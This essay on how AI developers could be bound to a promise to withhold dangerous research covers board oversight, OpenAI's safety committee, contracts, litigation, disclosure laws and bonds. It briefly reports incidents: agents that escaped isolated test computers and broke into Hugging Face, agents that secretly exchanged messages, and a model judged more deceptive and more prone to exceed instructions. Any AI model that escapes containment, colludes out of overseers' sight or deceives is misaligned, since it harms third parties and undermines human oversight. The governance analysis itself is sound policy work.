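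A panel with the same values as the public might not be strict enough, because it too could be tempted to allow one more paper to keep staff from leaving.

Economists have disagreed about whether the delegate needs unusual views. Lars Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, argued for giving an ordinary central bank an inflation target lower than the rate society wants by the amount the bank would otherwise overshoot. In his basic model, this removes the excess inflation without weakening the bank's response to shocks. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, showed that a strict banker can still help when the temptation to inflate varies and the government can't write an instruction for every case.

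Svensson's remedy would mean appointing people with ordinary views and giving them a trigger slightly lower than the public wants. That could work for dangers that a standard test can measure. For most papers, Herrendorf and Lockwood's point seems more important. Nobody can write detailed instructions about methods that researchers have not yet invented, so the developer will have to rely partly on the judgement of the people it appoints.

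Rogoff also assumes that the government cannot dismiss the banker when high interest rates start to hurt. A developer's delegate needs similar protection from the people whose plans it blocks. It also needs the power to make the final decision on publication, and a way to learn about dangerous results without relying on the people who want to publish them. Without these, delegation only replaces the doubtful promise to stop publishing with a doubtful promise to keep the delegate.

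### The board that dismissed Altman

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit had full legal control of the business, and its outside members owned no shares in it. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on its board. It offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him, Adam D'Angelo, remained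 on the board.

A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, although his conduct had not required it. But they could not make employees stay. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the non-profit would have controlled a laboratory with few staff, and those who left would have continued the same research under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

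According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the chief executive's dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety, so it did not test a safety veto. The directors also gave staff very little explanation, which made it hard to win support. Refusing to publish one paper would upset far fewer people than dismissing a popular chief executive. But a panel that repeatedly refused papers from the most sought-after researchers could still face the same threat, particularly if a rival was ready to hire them.

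The old board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The New York Times reported that, shortly before his dismissal, Altman had complained to Toner about an academic paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. The public may want outside directors who are independent enough to publish criticism, but managers will be less willing to confide in them.

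### OpenAI's committee after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. To do this, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. The non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Much of what OpenAI promised the state attorneys general concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit's board. Altman sat on the original committee. In 2024 OpenAI made it independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could then delay a release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee this authority on its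 own, and requires a contract between the company and the non-profit that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

| What the committee needs | What OpenAI promised | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The chair may attend all the company's board meetings and receives what its directors receive | He depends on what managers tell the directors |
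| Power | The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" |
| Protection from removal | The chair may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority | California gets notice but no veto under this clause |

The company's directors also have to ignore shareholders' profits when deciding safety and security questions. This is close to Rogoff's idea, except that the same people have to consider profits in most of their other decisions. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, described the committee's intended role as "pretty active" and the arrangement as unusual, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025),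 that the committee would consider everything from weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

None of this clearly covers research papers. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". It can halt the release of "models or AI systems", but a paper describing a training method is neither. OpenAI could reasonably treat publishing a dangerous method as a safety issue, and its directors would then have to ignore profits when deciding whether to publish it. The approval contract might mention papers, but OpenAI has not made it public.

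The undertakings refer to publishing only indirectly, through the Charter. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Those principles include the forecast that OpenAI will publish less, but requiring the company to use them does not create a rule about any particular paper.

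Another clause could make it harder to publish. The non-profit is entitled to see the company's advanced research when it reasonably needs to, but the California agreement requires the arrangements to preserve the value of the intellectual property. The non-profit could therefore see a harmless method that the company was keeping secret for profit, but have no right to share it.

### How the committee acted in 2026

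Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reported this testimony and accepted that the committee had used its power. The coalition did not know which models were involved or why the committee wanted to delay them.

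That July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with oversight from the committee.

The coalition was more concerned about what had happened before the review. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since May. After they crashed an internal server in July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about any of this. The coalition also found no public evidence that the non-profit had staff to help oversee the company, and pointed out that the committee's members were part-time. Every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses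 that are significant customers of OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that even a well-staffed committee might have missed the danger if it relied on senior managers. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not know that the message board existed or why the messages mattered, so they could not have warned a committee. A committee that decides on publication has the same weakness, because a junior researcher may understand that a method is dangerous long before anyone tells a director.

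OpenAI responded by pausing some training, requiring more monitoring, and writing clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart. It presented the incident as a warning to the whole industry. The measures are sensible, but most of them strengthen management's control over the models rather than address the coalition's complaint, which was about the committee's control over management.

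On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest danger level for hacking in its safety framework. The coalition had objected that OpenAI classed the model at this level before updating the framework to say what safeguards such a model needs. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI described stronger protections and better test results but admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The overview leaves out what the committee decided and why. When a model has passed the thresholds a company prepared for, outsiders have to rely heavily on the committee's judgement, so they would benefit from knowing its reasons.

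At the end of the month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI but thought that a private company should not be making such decisions. The decision shows that OpenAI can give up a launch, but it is weak evidence about the committee, because managers who agree that a model is unsafe have no reason to overrule anyone.

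A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had made an appointment similar to the kind Rogoff proposed. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, joined the non-profit's board and the committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it enough. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second non-profit-only director that OpenAI had promised to have by late October.

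One cautious member cannot outvote the others, but he can ask questions they might not think of. Christiano himself wrote that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can check from outside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme that began in November with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The committee may also learn more from this programme. If the assessors could report directly to the committee, its members would no longer depend entirely on managers for information.

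### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets outsiders choose some of its directors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that carries the right to elect and remove those directors. When Anthropic described the Trust in September 2023, it could choose one of the five directors and was to choose a majority within four years. Christiano was one of the first five trustees, and left in 2024 to work for the American government.

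The Trust's appointees include Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Such directors can bring independence and business experience, but their backgrounds alone are not a reason to choose them as Rogoff's strict central banker. They are also responsible for the whole company, so they will weigh a paper's danger against how publishing it affects hiring, revenue and everything else.

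Anthropic's trustees have no announced power to block the release of a paper or a model. They can replace directors who make bad decisions, but a paper would be public long before a new board met. Their right to be consulted about changes to the company's safety framework did not preserve its promise to pause.

Most amendments to the Trust need the trustees' agreement, but under what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic's 2023 account did not give the percentages, and the company did not publish the trust agreement with it, so outsiders could not calculate how many investors it would take to remove the safeguard.

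There is good reason to let someone change the Trust, because the trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with the company, and a small group that nobody can remove might become careless or eccentric. But the investors who have that power might also lose the most from a decision to stop. A fairer arrangement would require someone without shares, such as a court or a public official, to agree that the trustees had failed.

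### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders sought more independence after selling their company. Google bought the laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it did not name publicly. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because its founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. They had considered forms used by non-profits. Google rejected the plan, and DeepMind told its staff that spring that the talks were over.

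The founders had their greatest bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted DeepMind and other buyers might have offered better terms. By 2021 Google owned the laboratory and paid for its researchers and computers. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, and the reports of six-month delays for commercially valuable papers appeared in 2025.

An independent DeepMind might still have held those papers back, because it would have needed funding. But a board with a duty to the public could at least have demanded a reason for each delay. A developer that wants such a board later should write its powers into the sale or investment agreement while it still has bargaining power.

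### A panel that can refuse publication

A body meant to enforce a promise to stop publishing could have a much narrower job than running a company. Suppose a developer sets up a panel of five, with two of its own researchers and three outsiders who own no shares in it or its rivals. The outsiders serve a single five-year term, so they don't have to please anyone to be reappointed, and they are paid from a fund that the company can't withdraw.

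1. Researchers register a project when they start it. Before they publish a paper, release code or give a talk, they send the material to the panel's own staff.
2. The staff approve most of it within a few days and pass doubtful cases to the panel.
3. The panel can approve a paper, remove a detail, delay publication while other people prepare defences, or refuse.
4. Managers cannot overrule a refusal, but it expires after two years unless the panel renews it.
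5. Managers can still withhold a harmless paper for commercial reasons. They must record those reasons where the panel can read them, and may not describe the decision as a safety measure.

The expiry date matters because knowledge spreads, so a refusal may soon protect nothing. The record of commercial reasons is meant for the opposite failure, in which a developer stops publishing early for profit. The panel could only expose this, because it cannot make the developer publish.

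The reviews would take a modest amount of working time. If a developer produces 600 papers a year, 60 of them need a full review, and each of the panel's five members spends six hours on each review, the panel works 1,800 hours a year, about as much as one full-time employee. The delay would do more harm, through lost credit and lost recruits, and each extra reader might leak a dangerous result.

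Most of the dangerous papers that get published might never have reached the panel. If its staff spot 80% of dangerous papers and the panel refuses 90% of those, it stops only 72%. If the staff spotted only 70%, the panel could stop at most 70%, even if it judged every paper correctly. The panel could estimate how many its staff miss by reading a random sample of the papers they approved. Researchers who disagree with an approval should also be able to contact the panel without telling their managers.

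Members may also block too many papers. If a paper they approved helps someone make a weapon, they will be blamed, but few people will hear about a useful paper they blocked. Rogoff's overly strict central banker is the equivalent in monetary policy. Publishing the number of refusals each year, and letting another group of experts review old ones in confidence, would give members some reason to be careful about refusals as well as approvals.

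Biologists have tried a similar kind of review, but its recommendations weren't binding. In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that two journals omit key methods from papers on bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, after the scientists had revised the papers, the board supported publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared that year. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the omitted details only to the people who needed them. The review also began after the work was finished and one of the scientists had discussed his results at a conference, so a panel for AI research should hear about projects much earlier.

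The bird flu board had little to lose from its decision. An AI developer's panel might one day have to refuse publication of the company's most valuable paper while the company's best researchers threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The panel would have a better chance of prevailing than the bird flu board had if it could explain its reasons to the researchers and they had accepted its authority when they joined. The directors might still abolish the panel, since a board that creates one by a simple resolution can usually dissolve it with another. Someone outside the company therefore needs the right to object to its abolition.

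## What contracts, courts and laws can bind

If a developer gives an outsider the legal right to enforce its promise to stop publishing, its managers can no longer drop the promise on their own. Unlike a panel that the board created, the outsider's right is not something the board can abolish. The outsider still has to notice a breach and want to act on it, and may release the developer from the promise in return for something else.

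### The AGI clause

OpenAI once had a contract with Microsoft whose terms depended on a capability. When Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. Willison (2026) traces the clause through the companies' later statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

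The Charter's definition of AGI is too vague to serve as the trigger in a contract worth billions. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure, but it has little to do with danger, since a system that can design a virus might earn nothing.

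In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This was close to a promise to stop publishing, because reaching a stated capability would have ended the sharing of methods, although only with one partner.

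The arrangement lasted six months. Under terms announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and the payments it receives from OpenAI no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Willison and The Verge both concluded from this that the AGI clause was dead. The effect on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research is less clear.

Both companies may have had good reasons for the change, since neither could plan around an unpredictable date. But two parties can also gain by dropping a term that is good for everybody else. Suppose enforcing such a clause would cost Microsoft 50 and be worth 30 to OpenAI and 40 to the public. Enforcement would do more good than harm, but Microsoft could pay OpenAI 40 to drop the clause, leaving each company 10 better off and the public 40 worse off. The public might have gained from the real clause too,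 if it had kept the most powerful systems out of a purely commercial licence, but the public had no say in the change. Investors had more influence. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors insisted to him that the non-profit's board must not endanger their money again.

Naming the public as the beneficiary of a contract would not be enough to prevent the parties from renegotiating it. American courts generally let the parties change their agreement until the beneficiary has relied on it, sued over it or accepted it at their request. A developer that wants to prevent this should therefore name someone who must consent to any change and cannot profit from agreeing to one, such as a public official. OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general partly meet this standard.

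The 2019 contract also gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. This restriction was well designed to enforce secrecy, because Microsoft would have noticed a breach immediately and lost money from it. But a commercial partner is poorly suited to protecting the public interest, since it will want a profitable method to stay secret whether or not the method is dangerous.

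### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He claimed he gave it on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. A condition to keep sharing is the opposite of a promise to stop publishing, but both raise the question of whether anyone can enforce what a laboratory promised when it was founded.

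In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue OpenAI as a donor, even though much of his money had passed through funds that he could advise but did not own (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in the state. Its courts then began to allow suits by people with a special interest in a trust, including some donors. In one case, a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and was allowed to sue when the university did not appoint a qualified person.

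The judge left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had attached the conditions to his donations. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI's founding certificate would have counted against Musk's claim about openness, because in it OpenAI undertook only to "seek to" open source its technology, "when applicable". His reply of "Yup" to Sutskever's plan to share less would also have counted against it.

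On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI had argued that the donations came with no commitment to stay a non-profit, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. The jurors did not have to decide whether that was true, because they were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if they found the claims out of time, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

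Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Other parts of the case, mostly about competition law, were still open, so he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which he requested on 19 May. By mid-August she had not entered it, he had not filed a notice of appeal, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute. His company xAI went to the appeal court that summer in a different case, about trade secrets (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

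An appeal would be difficult because appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact that are supported by substantial evidence. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge described the date by which Musk should have sued as a question of fact, and said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) suggests that the unusual use of an advisory jury could matter, since its verdict has no formal standing with a higher court.

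Courts have not settled whether a laboratory's founding statements can create a duty to share its research, or a duty to stop sharing it. The January ruling helps donors, but it is one trial judge's interpretation of California law. It does not help a researcher who took a lower salary because of the same statements, or a member of the public who believed them.

### Why promises that fade are hard to enforce

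The time limit for suing matters for publication promises because developers tend to change their practice gradually. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "the opposite of open". He later argued that OpenAI had changed by degrees and that he could not have known the full extent until 2023, but the jury disagreed. An outsider who sues over the first withheld or dangerous paper has little evidence, but may lose the right to sue by waiting for a clear pattern.

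A contract could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to certify in writing every year that it has kept its promise. Each false certificate would be a new breach with its own time limit for suing.

Musk also accused OpenAI's leaders of fraud. In California, making a promise without intending to keep it can be fraud. The court record includes private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, around the time he and Altman were assuring Musk of their commitment to the non-profit. OpenAI's leaders were considering a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

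Few promisers leave evidence like this, and fraud law covers only the less typical case, a promise that was insincere when made. A time-inconsistent promise can be sincere when it is made, so a developer that meant its promise in 2018 and changed its mind in 2026 has not committed fraud. Only a duty to perform, such as one created by a contract, would bind it.

### Laws on published frameworks

Several governments now require large AI developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows it. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

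| | Duty | When the developer changes its framework | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publishes a material change and its reasons within 30 days | California's attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same | Largely the same | New York's attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
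| EU Code, safety chapter | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Records the change and its reasons for the AI Office | European Commission, under the AI Act; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these duties requires a developer to stop publishing research. They cover testing models, protecting weights, reporting incidents and deciding whether to release a model. A developer can publish a paper about a training method without triggering any of them, because the paper is not a model.

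SB 53 could still apply to such a promise indirectly. A developer has to comply with its own framework, so if the framework included its publication rule, the attorney general could argue that breaking the rule was a violation. The developer might reply that the statute covers only the subjects a framework must contain, and no court has decided this question. A developer that wanted to be believed could still put the rule in its framework, where breaking it would risk a penalty that breaking a rule on its blog does not.

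A million-dollar penalty would be minor for a company with billions in revenue, although a finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt more. The developer could also avoid the penalty by amending the framework first. It would have to publish its reasons, which would help prevent unexplained changes like those *Silent Revision* found, but it would not have to wait or get anyone's consent.

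One exclusion in SB 53 even works against restraint in publishing. The law does not count a model's release of dangerous information as a catastrophic risk if people can find substantially the same information from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion is reasonable, since the model adds little danger in that case. But if a developer publishes a dangerous recipe in a paper, the law could stop counting it as a catastrophic risk when the developer's model gives out the same recipe.

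These laws do more for the other half of the promise, to keep sharing safety findings. SB 53 sets a minimum of disclosure that large developers can't legally abandon for profit. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

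Legislators can also release developers from their obligations. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports both American laws, a similar Illinois bill and the EU Code. It also wants Congress to create a national system and then override state laws on the same risks. A national law might be stricter than California's, especially if it required the government tests of advanced models that OpenAI proposes. But a company may find it easier to persuade Congress to replace a state's rule than to persuade that state's attorney general to drop it.

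### Misleading statements

American consumer-protection law can punish a company for a broken promise without proof that it meant to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' details and was trying to sell them to pay its creditors. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid for the list to be destroyed. Toysmart's promise was time-inconsistent because the company had reason to make it while it wanted customers and to break it once it had no future business to protect. An outside enforcer helped to uphold it.

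Customers cared directly about their personal details, but it is harder to argue that people subscribe to a chatbot because its maker has promised not to publish dangerous research. A court might accept that some business customers buy for that reason, particularly if the developer advertises its caution to them. The promise need not describe the product itself. In 2002 California's supreme court allowed a false-advertising case to proceed over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories.

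Whether a promise can be treated as deceptive depends on its wording, as much as it would in a contract. OpenAI's forecast that it would publish less is almost impossible to treat as deceptive, whereas its early statement that it would not keep information private for private benefit was definite enough to test. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. The FTC has sometimes objected to this. In 2004 it acted against the education company Gateway Learning for applying a weaker privacy policy to data it had already collected, but nobody has a comparable claim on research that a developer has not yet done.

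Ordinary people can't sue under the FTC Act, so the FTC decides whether to bring a case and on what terms to settle it. Shareholders can sue a listed company such as Anthropic over false statements, but only if they lost money. If a company breaks its promise because publishing, or secrecy, is more profitable, its shareholders may have no loss to sue over.

### Legal restrictions on publication

Governments already have legal tools to stop people from publishing, and the most relevant one depends on consent. When Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968, he agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about the American withdrawal from Vietnam without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.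 The Supreme Court still ordered him to hand over all his profits because he had broken his duty to let the CIA review the text.

Many promises to stop publishing are weaker because a court would have to decide whether a paper was dangerous, which it would do badly. Making it the author's duty to submit the paper first avoids this problem. A developer could adopt the same rule for the kind of review panel described earlier, so that publishing without the panel's consent would be a breach even if the paper turned out to be harmless.

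The agreement bound Snepp because the CIA, which wanted the secrecy, could enforce it. An AI company that has its researchers sign such an agreement binds them to itself, so its managers can still approve a paper if they later decide to publish. To bind the company as well, the agreement would need to give an outside party, such as a government agency or a charity, the right to enforce it against the company. The remedy would also have to change. Taking away the profits from a book makes sense, but a research paper earns almost nothing directly, and its value to the company in recruits and reputation is hard to calculate.

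The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American patent office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and violating it can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force. But officials learn about inventions through patent applications, and AI developers can publish a training method or keep it as a trade secret without applying for a patent. An order can also remain in force long after the danger has passed, because the inventor cannot show the public what the government is keeping secret.

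The main American export controls generally exempt information that has been published or is about to be, so they would not usually stop a developer from publishing an AI method. They do restrict the transfer of listed technology to foreign countries, and even showing it to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. A developer could therefore need a licence to send a controlled method to one laboratory abroad, yet be free to put it on the internet.

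The exemption protects ordinary science, but it also means export controls can't hold a developer to a promise to stop publishing. Governments can narrow the exemption. American regulators still require notice when people publish some kinds of encryption code, and since 2020 they have controlled the online posting of certain files for making guns. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not models whose weights were already public. Four months later the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

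### Objections from free speech and open science

A law against publishing dangerous AI research would face strong constitutional objections in the United States, where courts are most suspicious of orders that block speech before it is published. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which Howard Morland had written from interviews and public sources. The government abandoned the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The judge had taken the danger seriously, but an order against one magazine could not keep the idea secret once others had worked it out.

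A voluntary agreement is easier to defend, because the developer has chosen to limit its own speech. Even so, three of the nine justices in *Snepp* objected to such a severe remedy when the government had shown no harm, and warned that officials could use a duty of review to delay criticism. At an AI company, a reviewer paid or licensed by the government might likewise be slow to approve a paper showing that a government system was unsafe.

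Scientists have also objected on practical grounds. In 1978 the patent office put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. Davida later sat on a committee of academics and officials that recommended that researchers voluntarily submit cryptography papers to the National Security Agency for review before publication. He alone dissented, arguing that restraints would damage research that ordinary people and businesses needed to protect their information. Public cryptography became essential to banking and online shopping, which supports his argument, but many researchers who took part in the voluntary review published without trouble.

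In 1985 the US government adopted a policy that the results of basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that officials should use formal classification when national security requires control. The rule is clear, but the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Most advanced AI research belongs to private companies, so limits on publishing it would have to come from the companies' own promises or a new law.

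Davida's objection is strongest against broad rules. A ban on publishing "advanced AI research" would cover safety work, embarrassing test results and methods that help small companies compete. A narrow duty to submit research from projects that crossed a stated threshold, with a deadline for the reviewer's answer and a right of appeal, would do much less damage, but it would miss dangerous ideas from projects below the threshold.

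### A bond that the developer can lose

A developer could back its promise by placing money with an independent trustee before it reaches the capability level at which it promised to stop publishing. The trustee would return the money if the developer kept its promise and give it to a charity otherwise. No leading AI developer is known to have done this for a promise about publishing.

Similarly, a 1977 law requires coal companies in the United States to post a bond before digging a surface mine. Regulators release the money in stages as the companies restore the land. Without the bond, a company would have little reason to pay for the repairs once it had sold the coal.

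If losing the bond leaves the developer free to keep publishing, the bond must be worth at least as much as the developer would gain by publishing until it would have stopped anyway. In the earlier worked example with k = 0.5, that total is 18, of which 4 comes from the first year of publishing after the trigger. The trustee can return 4 after the first year of restraint and 3.5 after the second, because the developer has less left to gain each year by breaking its promise.

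A pledge of a fixed sum is vulnerable to the "power shift" that Patell and Guest describe. The developer could instead pledge its own shares, whose value would rise with its success. One per cent of Anthropic would be worth $20 billion at its November 2026 valuation of $2 trillion.

Shares have the opposite weakness, because they guarantee little when a company is failing. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee repairs to mined land with little more than their own financial strength, and several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such guarantees outstanding. An AI developer close to collapse might publish its best methods to attract a buyer, just when its shares were worth least. A mixture of shares and cash would cover both cases better than either alone.

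The terms also have to prevent a friendly settlement between the developer and the trustee. The trustee should have no power to change the terms, because the developer would press it to return the money early. It should also gain nothing from a forfeit, or it would be too eager to find a breach. The trigger should be a simple event, such as publication without the review panel's consent. Even then, a bond only deters a developer from publishing after it should have stopped, so one that withholds harmless research for profit still gets its money back on time.

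### What outsiders can observe

A court or trustee can act on a forbidden publication, but may need the developer's private test results to establish that the work had crossed the threshold for withholding it. Withheld research is much harder to judge, because outsiders see neither the findings nor the reasons for withholding them.

Lawsuits can reveal motives, because courts can order companies to hand over private documents. Brockman's notes show how much this can uncover, but they became public more than eight years after he wrote them, and only because Musk could afford a long case and persuaded a judge that he had the right to bring it. Employees can report sooner, and SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation of the law. But like the British rules, it does little to help a researcher whose harmless paper was blocked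 for profit.

Regular access for outsiders would be better. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could probably tell whether a model had reached a trigger, since they specialise in testing models. If they could also read the discussions about particular papers, they might find out why managers had withheld those papers.

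The arrangements so far are poorly suited to that second task. The evaluators assess the safety of models and of the company's practices, not its decisions about publishing. Anthropic excludes model designs from METR's access, so METR could not judge whether a design was too dangerous to publish. And if a developer can redact findings, as OpenAI did in its pilot, an evaluator might discover a false excuse and be unable to tell anyone.

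A small team could check a developer's reasons for withholding results if it had a complete list of them. Suppose a developer withholds 200 results in a year, citing safety for all of them, and an evaluator reads 20 chosen at random. If 40 of the 200 were harmless and withheld for profit, there is about a 99% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If 10 were, the chance is about 66%. The evaluator would need enough expertise to recognise a false reason. Managers could also keep a result off the list by cancelling the project before anyone wrote it up, though registering projects when they begin would make that harder.

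The developer can also end the evaluators' access, since it pledged that access voluntarily. A contract could at least give the evaluators the right to announce that the developer had removed or narrowed their access, even if they could not reveal what they had seen. Customers, staff and regulators would then know that checks on the developer's reasons had stopped or weakened.
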